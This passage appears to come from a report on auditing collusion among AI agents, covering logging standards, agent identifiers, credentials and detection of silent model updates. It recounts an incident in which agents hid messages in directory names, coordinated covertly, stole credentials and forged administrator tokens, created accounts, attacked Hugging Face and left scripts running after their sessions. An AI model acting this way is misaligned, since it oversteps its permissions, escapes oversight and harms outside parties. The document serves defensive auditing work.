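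It is hard to define when an agent has read a message. OpenAI's agents wrote their messages in directory names, so listing the directory delivered all the messages at once. By the evening of 9 July, one such listing had reached 14 megabytes. An access log that said only "listed directory" would not show which messages an agent received or which ones it noticed. The log should therefore identify the text that the system returned, and the transcript should show how much of it entered the model's input.

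A channel's log cannot show whether a message affected the agent that read it. Wijk and colleagues counted a read only if the agent did something non-trivial with the message. Their AI classifier then scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing. For some charts they squared the scores, so a message that redirected an agent counted 25 times as much as one that barely affected it. These scores depend on an AI's judgement, but they are closer to what an auditor wants than a count of messages.

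### What current standards record

Many deployers will build their logs on existing standards. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that monitoring software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. For every model call, the conventions require only the type of operation and the name of the provider. They require other fields, such as the requested model, when available.

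The same opt-in rule applies to the arguments and results of tool calls, which matter more for detecting collusion. Selling agent 117 writes its note through a tool, so a default record would show that an agent used a file-writing tool at 09:14, but not the folder or the text. The company might not notice the gap, because the monitoring would appear to work. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows how to add OpenTelemetry to a program with one line of code, and notes that capturing prompts and replies needs a separate setting.

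Even with content switched on, the conventions record the chat history given to the model at each call, not a log of individual messages. A note that an agent read at 09:15 can therefore appear again in every later call, and an auditor has to find its first appearance. According to Greptime, earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event, and version 1.37 replaced this with the combined history. Software that follows the conventions may also shorten long messages.

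OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for an agent's identifier, name and version and for a conversation identifier, but requires each only where it is available or applicable. The fields for creating and running an agent do not include a message's recipient, its readers or the message it answers. Deployers can add these fields themselves, but they will probably do so in different ways. The conventions are also unfinished. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had no official release on 21 August.

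W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, addresses the narrower problem of matching records from programs that call each other over the web. The calling program adds a short header containing an identifier for the whole chain of calls and another for the immediate caller. The header contains no message text or list of readers, and it works only if each program passes it on. If agent 117 writes a file to a folder and agent 42 opens it a minute later, the folder does not forward the header, and the two actions look unrelated. The company could close this gap by storing the writer's identifiers with the file.

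The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks. In Google Cloud's reference documentation, each message has an identifier, a context, an optional task, content, a role that shows which side of the exchange sent it, and room for extra metadata. Messages have no standard field for the sender's name, the time or the readers, so the deployer has to add those when logging them.

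The protocol affects where to put the recorder and what it can capture. An early version of the specification from Google allows an agent to send updates later to a web address that the other side has supplied. A recorder that watches only requests and their immediate replies would miss these updates. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. This makes trade between firms practical, but the company in the example can log only what a supplier's agent said, not why.

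### Full content or metadata alone

Metadata records who sent a message, to whom, when and through which channel, but not the message's text. It takes less space to store than the text and exposes less private information. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes monitoring its agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions without monitoring the contents of individual conversations, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic reports that this helped it diagnose failures and discover unexpected behaviour.

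Metadata could also help the invented company. It could show that 60 selling agents opened the photograph folder on Monday morning, which is odd enough to investigate. But it could not show whether they were sharing minimum prices or captions, so the company could not judge from metadata alone what the contact was for. Anthropic's task was also easier, because it was trying to find out why its system failed, not what its agents were trying to achieve together.

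Metadata can also contain message content. A directory name is normally metadata, but in July OpenAI's agents put their messages in directory names. A deployer that logged "metadata only" would have kept much of the conversation, despite telling its privacy officers otherwise. If it had removed long names to save space, it would have destroyed the evidence.

For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content separately and putting a reference to it in the monitoring record. The deployer can then restrict who reads the messages while engineers continue to use the metadata. Separate storage is the best default for an audit, subject to privacy law and retention limits.

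A deployer that cannot keep the text can keep a hash, a short code calculated from it. Identical texts give identical hashes, so an auditor can show that one agent received exactly what another wrote, or that a copy produced later is genuine. A hash does not reveal what an unknown message meant, and a paraphrase gives a different hash. Hashing also offers little privacy for short, predictable messages. Someone who suspects that a message contains a price could hash every plausible price until one matches, unless the deployer includes a secret key in the calculation.

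Monitoring systems often store only a sample of their records to save money. A deployer that independently kept a random 10% of writes and 10% of reads would have both the write and the read for only about 1% of exchanges. OpenTelemetry recommends that any routine for storing content separately run even for operations that sampling would otherwise drop. Deployers can likewise record read events even when sampling would drop them.

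### Estimating completeness by tracing messages

A deployer can estimate how completely its transcripts cover a channel's activity by drawing messages at random from the channel's log and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The estimate is the share of messages whose action it finds.

Wijk and colleagues checked their early transcripts in this way. They sampled 100 messages, excluding files, and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the writers of only 3 of these in the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found the writers of 6. OpenAI also sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to their writers.

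Small samples leave wide uncertainty. The investigators published counts without intervals, but the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, can supply them. If p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 out of 15, this gives 7% to 45%.

| Messages sampled | Transcripts searched | Traced | 95% interval |
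|---|---|---|---|
| 15 about the attack | About 285 | 3 (20%) | 7% to 45% |
| The same 15, searched more thoroughly | About 285 | 6 (40%) | 20% to 64% |
| About 300 about the attack | About 285 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| 100 on any subject | About 1,300 | 93 to the exact action | 86% to 97% |
| The same 100 | About 1,300 | 99 to an agent | 95% to 99.8% |

The first sample alone showed that the transcripts probably covered less than half of the attack-related messages. A deployer needs about 100 messages to estimate a share to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to estimate it to within 5. If it traces 300 messages and finds every one, it can be fairly confident that no more than about 1% are missing.

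The rise from 3 to 6 came from better searching, since the transcripts were the same. The intervals do not account for search errors, because they were calculated as if every failed search meant a missing message. A deployer can measure how often the search misses messages by including some whose writers it already knows and counting how many the search finds. If the channel's log and the transcripts both included identifiers, the deployer could match every message automatically without searching.

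The choice of messages can also introduce bias. Wijk and colleagues decided whether a message concerned the attack by looking at what the agents that wrote and read it were doing. They had less evidence when those agents' transcripts were missing, so the 15 messages may leave out some of the hardest to trace.

In the final check, which was much more reassuring, an AI analyst located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and, the investigators believe, identified the agent behind six more. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, apparently because it counts one message twice.) The sample alone supports a lower limit of about 95%, slightly below the investigators' "well over 95%". The sample included messages on every subject, so if only about 15 of the 100 concerned the attack, as in the earlier sample, the check provides little evidence about whether the attack was covered equally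 well.

A deployer should examine the messages it cannot trace, because their pattern can matter more than their number. Suppose the invented company traces 88 of 100 notes from the photograph folder. The gap is probably harmless if the other 12 all date from one hour when the company's logging system was down. But if all 12 came from one agent whose transcript has disappeared, the company should find out why.

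Tracing logged messages to transcripts cannot reveal an unrecorded channel, because the sample comes only from recorded ones. A deployer should therefore also draw random write actions from the transcripts and look for each in the channel logs. An action with no match may be a failed post, a falsified result or a message sent through a channel missing from the inventory. Neither check can find messages sent over an unlogged channel between agents that have no transcripts.

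## Identifying each agent and its operator

An agent identifier lets an auditor match messages to transcripts, but the deployer also has to link it to the agent or program that launched the instance, the task the instance received, the credential it used, and the person or organisation it acts for. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a caller may use it, such as a password, key or access token.

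Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare an identifier for an individual AI agent to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and links to its maintenance history. They argue that existing labels are too coarse for AI. User accounts distinguish between users, but not between two agents working for the same user. Access tokens for online services usually identify a user or a device, and they don't identify an agent across services.

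### A small family tree

Suppose that on Monday morning the invented company's scheduling program launches two selling agents, and one of them launches a helper:

- Scheduling program
  - Selling agent 117: renew the contract with customer 88
    - Helper 117-1: find out what customer 88 paid last year
  - Selling agent 42: prepare a quote for customer 31

All three agents run inside one application, "sales-app". At 09:14 agent 117 writes a note in the photograph folder, and a minute later an agent reads it.

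| What happened | Log with application names | Log with agent identifiers and parents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 117 read its own note | sales-app wrote; sales-app read | 117 wrote; 117 read |
| The helper read the note | sales-app wrote; sales-app read | 117 wrote; 117-1, launched by 117, read |
| Agent 42 read the note | sales-app wrote; sales-app read | 117 wrote; 42, launched by the scheduler, read |

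Only the last case involves contact between agents with separate tasks. An agent that reads its own note is using the folder as a memory aid, and an agent that briefs its helper is delegating, which the company allows. An auditor who had only application names would have to treat all three cases as suspicious or all three as harmless.

Launch records show which agent launched which, but not which agent took orders from which. OpenAI's agents were each supposed to work alone, so launch records would not have connected them. Yet Wijk and colleagues examined 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An auditor should therefore draw one tree from the launch records and another from the messages, and examine the links that appear only in the message tree.

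The deployer also needs a rule for when one instance ends and another begins. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an instance reloaded from a saved state should keep its identifier, because its history helps explain its behaviour. If a user goes back to an earlier point and continues in two directions, each branch should get its own identifier, linked to their common ancestor.

An agent that a machine reset returns to an earlier state of memory can mistake its own messages for someone else's. The hypothetical company could keep the agent's identifier after a reset but add a run number, so that an auditor can see that "117, run 2" read a note from "117, run 1".

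### A shared login and self-chosen names

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for the package repository, so the login could not show which agent had left a note. OpenAI had recognised the general problem, since its network controls were partly meant to address "insufficient attribution" of what a model did online.

OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads after the outage of 4 July, but on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Requests made with those tokens no longer carried even the shared name.

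Account names can also mislead, because agents can create accounts themselves. On 26 June, agents used stolen administrator rights to create two repository accounts. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The access log therefore included accounts that did not come from OpenAI's staff.

At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that belonged to real people, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset. One agent chose a stolen token because its account looked well established and so more likely to get approval. In a log that recorded only the account, the agent's actions would have looked like the owner's, so a deployer has to record the credential and the agent separately.

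In their messages, many agents named themselves after their tasks, so several names could look almost the same. Wijk and colleagues believe that agents 23619B, 23619E and 23619F shared a task. The agent that founded the message board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task chose PHASEONE with a different ending so that others could tell them apart. Members of one team also called each other by single letters, so an agent could have a long name on the board and a short one within its team.

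The investigators were not confident that each name usually belonged to the same agent throughout until they received the fuller set of transcripts. Identifiers from OpenAI's infrastructure would have let them look this up.

The agents had the same difficulty. On the morning of 13 July, one admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. Another reasoned: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

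Some agents responded by signing their messages. Each generated a pair of cryptographic keys, published one beside its name and signed each message with the other, which it kept secret. Others could then check that a message came from whoever held the secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages in total.

An auditor could use signatures of this kind to group messages from the same key holder, but not to identify which instance holds the key, because nobody had checked the agent's identity when it first published a key. The scheme also depended on agents checking the signatures, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without doing so.

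### Issuing identifiers and credentials

A name is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot choose it, and a credential identifies an agent only if no other agent has it. The infrastructure should therefore issue the identifier and tie it to a separate credential for each instance. In the invented company, this could work as follows:

1. The scheduling program creates an identifier for each agent it launches. It enters the identifier in a register with the agent's parent, its task, its model version and the employee or team it acts for.
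2. It gives the agent a credential that expires when the task ends.
3. When the agent uses a shared folder or messaging tool, that system checks the credential and writes the matching identifier in its log. It ignores any name in the message itself.
4. An agent that wants a helper has to ask the scheduling program for one, so the helper gets its own identifier and credential.
5. When an agent stops, the scheduling program cancels the credential and records the time and the reason.

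The fourth step also has to cover scripts that an agent leaves running. One of OpenAI's agents had a script that posted to the board hours after the agent's transcript ended. If the script has its own identifier, with the agent recorded as its parent, an auditor can tell an automatic message from one that the agent chose to send.

Chan and colleagues describe three ways to defeat an ID system: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging a new one, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Standard encryption protects against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. The third attack is the hardest to prevent when agents collude, because the ID's owner may hand it over willingly. OpenAI's agents routinely posted credentials on their board for others to use.

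A deployer can make borrowing credentials harder by tying each one to the machine or isolated environment where its agent runs. If agent 117's credential arrives from agent 42's machine, the folder can reject it and log the attempt. This fails if both agents run on one machine with nothing separating them, or if agent 42 asks agent 117 to post on its behalf. In the second case, the log would correctly identify 117 as the sender, and an auditor would need a record of the earlier request to discover 42's involvement.

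The system that issues identities must also be out of the agents' reach. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents took over the package repository, read its key for signing administrator tokens and forged a token that the repository accepted. If the same key had also signed the agents' identities, the agents could have created as many identities as they liked. Comparing the register with the accounts on each shared system would at least expose accounts that the company never issued.

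The deployer cannot rely on the provider alone to identify each agent and its operator. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can build a system on top of two separately hosted AI instances, and the company hosting them would not detect the combination. The invented company's provider might see thousands of requests from one customer account without knowing which came from agent 117 and which from agent 42.

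### Proposals and standards in 2026

Chan and colleagues propose an identifier in two parts, one for the AI system and one for the instance. They suggest linking it to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. The agent's requests to outside services would include the ID.

In their example, an agent creates several others, possibly through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The authors concede that police could also trace the callers' internet addresses, so IDs might only save time in this case. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs would also be useful during an incident. Operating systems give each running program a number so that an administrator can monitor or restrict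 that program alone, and agent IDs would allow the same for individual agents.

The most active official effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project's aims include linking each agent's actions to its identity and linking the agent to the user who delegated the work. The paper left basic questions open, such as whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task and whether to tie that identity to particular hardware.

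The paper drew more than 600 responses. In August, Fisher argued in *Back to the Future* (2026) that agents need the same identity foundation as people and ordinary programs. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for records that the agent cannot alter.

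These principles closely match what an audit of coordination needs, but they are not yet a standard that a deployer can adopt. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all of them. In the programme for a conference that November, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration project as planned. It is meant to end in a practice guide, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites comments on a rolling basis. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American federal agencies must now use for AI.)

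Meanwhile, deployers can build on the standards that Booth and colleagues list. Each covers part of the job.

| Standard | What it provides | What the deployer still has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Tokens that authorise a program to use a service | A different token for each agent |
| OpenID Connect | Tokens with information about who has logged in | A link from that person to the agent acting for them |
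| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Cryptographic identities for running programs | A separate identity for each agent when many run inside one program |
| SCIM | Automatic creation, updating and removal of identities across systems | Proof of which agent is calling, which SCIM does not provide |

A company could follow all four and still be unable to tell its agents apart. For example, if it registered sales-app as one program under SPIFFE, the folder's log would record the same cryptographically sound identity for agents 117, 117-1 and 42.

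### Privacy, cost and operators who do not take part

An agent's identifier can be a random string, but Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of the activity recorded under it could be enough to identify the agent's user. Thieves could steal the database that links agents to people, and governments could demand it. Outside firms could also track a long-lived agent across transactions, as websites track people with cookies, and try to influence the agent's choices.

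Their main reply is selective disclosure, showing each party only the attributes it needs. The invented company could show a supplier a random identifier and keep the employee's name in its own register. It could also give the agent a different identifier for each supplier, so that suppliers could not easily combine their records. This addresses the concern about outsiders better than the concern about employees, because their employer would still have a detailed record of the work they delegated.

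IDs can also lead to false accusations if people trust them too much. Chan and colleagues say that an ID should probably not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation, because somebody may have stolen it, as the agents did with Hugging Face users' tokens. An auditor should check an identifier against the agent's transcript and the machine the request came from before deciding who was responsible.

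The main burden is managing credentials, since unique strings are easy to generate. If each of the hypothetical company's 500 agents launches four helpers a day, the company has to issue and cancel 2,500 credentials daily, so it must automate the process. Older systems that accept only one password per application would need to be replaced or put behind a gateway. A fault in the issuing system could also stop every agent at once.

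Because of this burden, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, starting where agents can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions or contact with people. Agents that agree prices on a company's behalf would qualify. The company could start with the agents that can commit it to a contract and every system those agents can write to. It could leave out an agent that only summarises documents for one employee, but would have to revisit that choice if the agent gained access to a shared folder.

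Operators who do not take part are a more serious obstacle. People can run AI models on their own computers without getting an ID from any company, and somebody planning a fraud has good reason to do so. Chan and colleagues reply that banks, telephone companies and other services could require IDs or limit how much an agent without one can do. They cite secure web connections as a precedent. These became normal without central enforcement after browsers began warning users about sites that lacked them and a free service automated the certificates they require.

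The comparison with website certificates is encouraging but incomplete, because a browser can easily tell whether a site has a certificate, whereas a service may not know whether a caller is an agent, a person or an ordinary program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that traditional programs have no such IDs and that extending the ID system to all of them could be infeasible. Chan and colleagues also want agents without IDs to keep some access, which is fair to those agents' users but weakens the pressure to adopt IDs.

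This objection matters much less when a deployer audits only its own agents. The invented company decides what runs on its systems and can refuse any agent missing from its register, but it has no such power over other firms' agents.

### Contact between companies

When one of the company's purchasing agents negotiates with a supplier's agent, each firm has only part of the record. The company has the messages from the supplier's agent, but it can identify that agent only by the name the agent gave.

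Suppose a company's five purchasing agents each buy steel from the same supplier, and every reply is signed "Sales". The company cannot tell whether its agents are dealing with five sales agents or one. A single sales agent could pass information between the purchasing agents, even if they never write to one another. The supplier could resolve this by giving each of its agents a fixed random identifier and including it in every reply, which would not reveal anything sensitive.

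Law enforcement faces a similar difficulty. The abstract of an article carried by PYMNTS contrasts sellers' pricing algorithms, whose public prices agencies can audit, with agents that bargain in private for different clients. These agents could reach cartel-like results through unrecorded exchanges, leaving investigators no evidence. The NIST project will not solve this problem soon, because its concept paper left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

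OpenAI and Hugging Face had to match their records without a common identifier. They used the stolen credentials, the repository's address, and an account at a third company where the agents had stored files. The attack left these traces by accident, and two firms investigating an ordinary negotiation might have nothing so distinctive to compare.

A shared conversation identifier would simplify the comparison. The two systems agree on a random string when a negotiation starts, and each stores it with every message. Either firm can later ask the other for its records of that conversation, and neither has to match times and texts by hand or hand over unrelated records. The context field in the Agent2Agent protocol could hold this string. An identifier would probably not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because the agents sent many requests through the computers of other organisations,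 and those organisations had no reason to pass it on.

A signed receipt would add proof of what arrived. When the supplier's system receives an offer, it signs a statement containing the conversation identifier, a hash of the offer, the time and the identifier of the agent that will handle it, and the company keeps this receipt. If the supplier later produces a different text or denies receiving the offer, anyone with the supplier's public key can check the receipt against the company's copy of the offer. The firms need to exchange public keys through a trusted route before they start trading, or the receipts will have the same weakness as the agents' own signing scheme.

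A receipt shows that the supplier's system received a message, but not that its agent read or acted on it. The company also has to trust the supplier to assign identifiers honestly, because a supplier could sign for ten agents under one identifier. If the two agents move their conversation to another channel, there will be no receipts for it.

The company cannot get some records unless the supplier agrees to share them or a court orders it to. These records show which of the supplier's agents created which others, what instructions the supplier gave them, how they reasoned, and what they said to the company's competitors. The conversations with competitors may matter most, because when a supplier's agent quotes five rival buyers the same higher price, each buyer sees what looks like a response to a steel shortage.

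A supplier that profits from higher prices has little reason to open its records once a buyer complains. The buyer should therefore settle access in the contract, before trading starts. Both firms could keep identifiers and receipts for an agreed period and let an independent auditor compare the two sets, so that neither has to show the other its negotiating instructions.

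## Recording which model version and settings were running

Agents that run on the same model can act alike without any contact, and an update to that model can change the behaviour of hundreds of them at once. The result may look like an agreement. Before treating similar behaviour as evidence of collusion, an auditor needs to know which version each agent was running and when that version changed.

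The model version can change without any action by the deployer. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company with 500 agents that all requested the older model by name would have had all of them switched to the newer one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers also change safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that deployers use. It argues that deployers should manage such updates like new versions of other software they depend on.

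### What to record

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Provider and host | The company that trained the model and the company that served it |
| Weights | The name the agent requested, the name in the response and any fingerprint; a hash of the weight files if the deployer runs the model itself |
| System prompt | The full text of the agent's standing instructions |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and permissions |
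| Memory | Whatever the agent had stored from earlier work, copied at each version change |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, length limits and any sampling settings, including those left at their defaults |
| Supporting software | The program that runs the agent; for self-hosted models, also the inference software, number format and type of chip |
| Changes | The exact time of each change, and who or what made it |

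The deployer can store each full configuration once, give it an identifier and attach that identifier to every call an agent makes to the model. A configuration can change while an agent is working, so one entry per agent is not enough. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since September developers have been able to change GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort mid-conversation, and since late October they have been able to replace an agent's tools during a session in its Agents API.

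The host matters because many companies resell access to other companies' models. *KBF* (2026), which presents a method for auditing such resellers, notes that customers cannot directly verify which model answers them. Resellers have a reason to substitute budget models for flagship ones because budget models are cheaper.

The deployer should keep the text of each prompt rather than a link to the provider's copy. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompt objects to shut down on 30 November 2026, after which a log containing only a prompt's identifier would be of little use.

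An agent's memory matters most when its model version changes, because the new version inherits the old one's notes. If selling agent 117 at the invented company has the note "Customer 88 accepted 412", the new version may hold out for that price without opening the photograph folder. Old text can also hide the change itself. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a reseller could hide a substitution by leaving the claimed model's text in the conversation history.

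Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next tokens. The best known is temperature: at 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and higher values make its choices more random. Deployers now have less control over sampling than they used to. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the latest version of its interface, GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures, and Google has deprecated the setting. If a provider changes how it samples, the deployer's own settings will not show the change.

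Even routine changes in supporting software can mislead an auditor. In September, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version whose file-creation tool was named "write_to_file" instead of "write_file". An auditor who searched the transcripts for the old name would have seen the agents apparently stop creating files that month.

### What a deployer can know about a hosted model

A deployer that runs a model on its own machines can check the hash of the weights at any time, but one that uses a hosted model depends largely on the provider's version names and announcements.

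| Kind of name | Example | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | claude-sonnet-4-6 | The software that serves the model |
| Alias | chat-latest | The model itself, repeatedly |
| Redirected name | gemini-3.7-flash | The model itself, once the provider replaces it |

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to one fixed set of weights or is an alias for the latest version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date but refers to one fixed set of weights, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated version. The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI updated the model behind chat-latest four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026.

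A model's behaviour can change even when its name is fixed. Anthropic says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay the same, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, and kept both names. A purchasing agent that reads scanned price lists might have started to read them differently that day.

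Each response normally includes the name of the model that produced it. The deployer should store this name alongside the one it requested, together with any fingerprint the interface returns, which is a short code for the serving configuration. A change in the fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but an unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that the configuration stayed the same, because the provider supplies it, as it does the model name.

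*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI companies disclose about the models they serve. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently meant. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report. The study also covered seven hosting companies. One of them, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which shows that stronger identification is feasible. One person scored the companies' public documents and a second checked the scores, so the study measures disclosure, not how often models change.

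Some providers give deployers a second record of their usage. Anthropic lets customers export their usage broken down by access key and model. If the invented company gave each group of agents its own key, it could compare the export with its configuration log and look for agents running a version nobody had approved.

Retirement dates limit how long a deployer can repeat an agent's work on the same model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may get only about two weeks. It also publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so a company that began investigating in December what its Sonnet 4.5 agents did in October could no longer rerun them through Anthropic's own interface.

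Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, while Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor. A failure is more disruptive but better for an audit, because somebody will notice it. Another host may still offer a retired model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. However, the same weights can behave differently on another host if it uses different filters or stores the weights at lower precision.

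### Detecting a silent change from outputs

Researchers have reported large changes in the behaviour of model versions that were supposed to be fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes eight runs of an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and eight identical runs in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The study concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test software.

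*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a subtler change, in which the Claude version stayed the same but its behaviour differed. The model used extended reasoning on 59% of repeated questions in June and on all of them under a later configuration. One of the study's measures halved, while a related one stayed the same. Deployers checking for changes should therefore test the behaviour they care about, such as pricing, because a general test might miss the difference.

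The standard method for comparing outputs comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service under test, or to one service at two different times, and collects several answers to each. The distance between the two sets of answers is:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the service, E is an average over such pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers should match across the sets about as often as within them, and D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is larger than chance would explain, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled D is at least as large as the original.

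With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

The method detects small changes less reliably. In simulations, it always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method detected quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money, less than 20% of the time in smaller models. Differences in inference software alone could produce false results.

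Other methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider the researchers contacted confirmed a change.

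Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, tested for model changes in services that return only text. They looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the model alternates between the two tokens, but even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and stop the alternation. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's changelog confirmed that it had redirected one of those services to an entirely different model.

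Both methods depend on features that some of the newest models lack. GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities, and providers have been removing temperature settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026) needs neither feature and looks for a service that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Its developers at TokenRhythm Technologies run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising it finds each answer:

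z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is the surprisal (negative log probability) of the token that appeared, H is the expected surprisal, and σ² is its variance. The sums run over the whole answer. The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This accounts for honest differences in settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the answers in the same direction. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold derived from honest configurations.

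On 26 honest services, API-TAIL raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. In simulated audits where another model answered 10% of 200 requests, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of Gao's test and of the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught no substitutions in the settings where the developers compared the methods.

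API-TAIL had the most trouble detecting when one release of a model was used in place of the next, which is the kind of change that matters most here. In one setting, it never detected the previous release of Qwen when that release gave 10% of the answers, even with 400 requests, and it detected a 25% share only 7% of the time. These tests did not cover an ordinary update, where the new release gives every answer. The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model, so the method can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude.

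A deployer using a closed model can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Suppose the invented company sends its model 25 standard negotiation prompts every night, ten times each, and keeps the answers. If Gao's test finds a difference between Sunday's and Monday's answers, the company knows roughly when something changed, though not what. The company would need to start before any incident, and to check first that its contract allows the testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine AI companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

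### Why identical inputs can give different answers

An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same input. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when a question was repeated. Random sampling causes much of this variation in ordinary use, but some remains even at temperature 0.

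The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

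*LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects language models. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The chips split up their additions differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at 9:00 and at 9:05. This usually doesn't change the text, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

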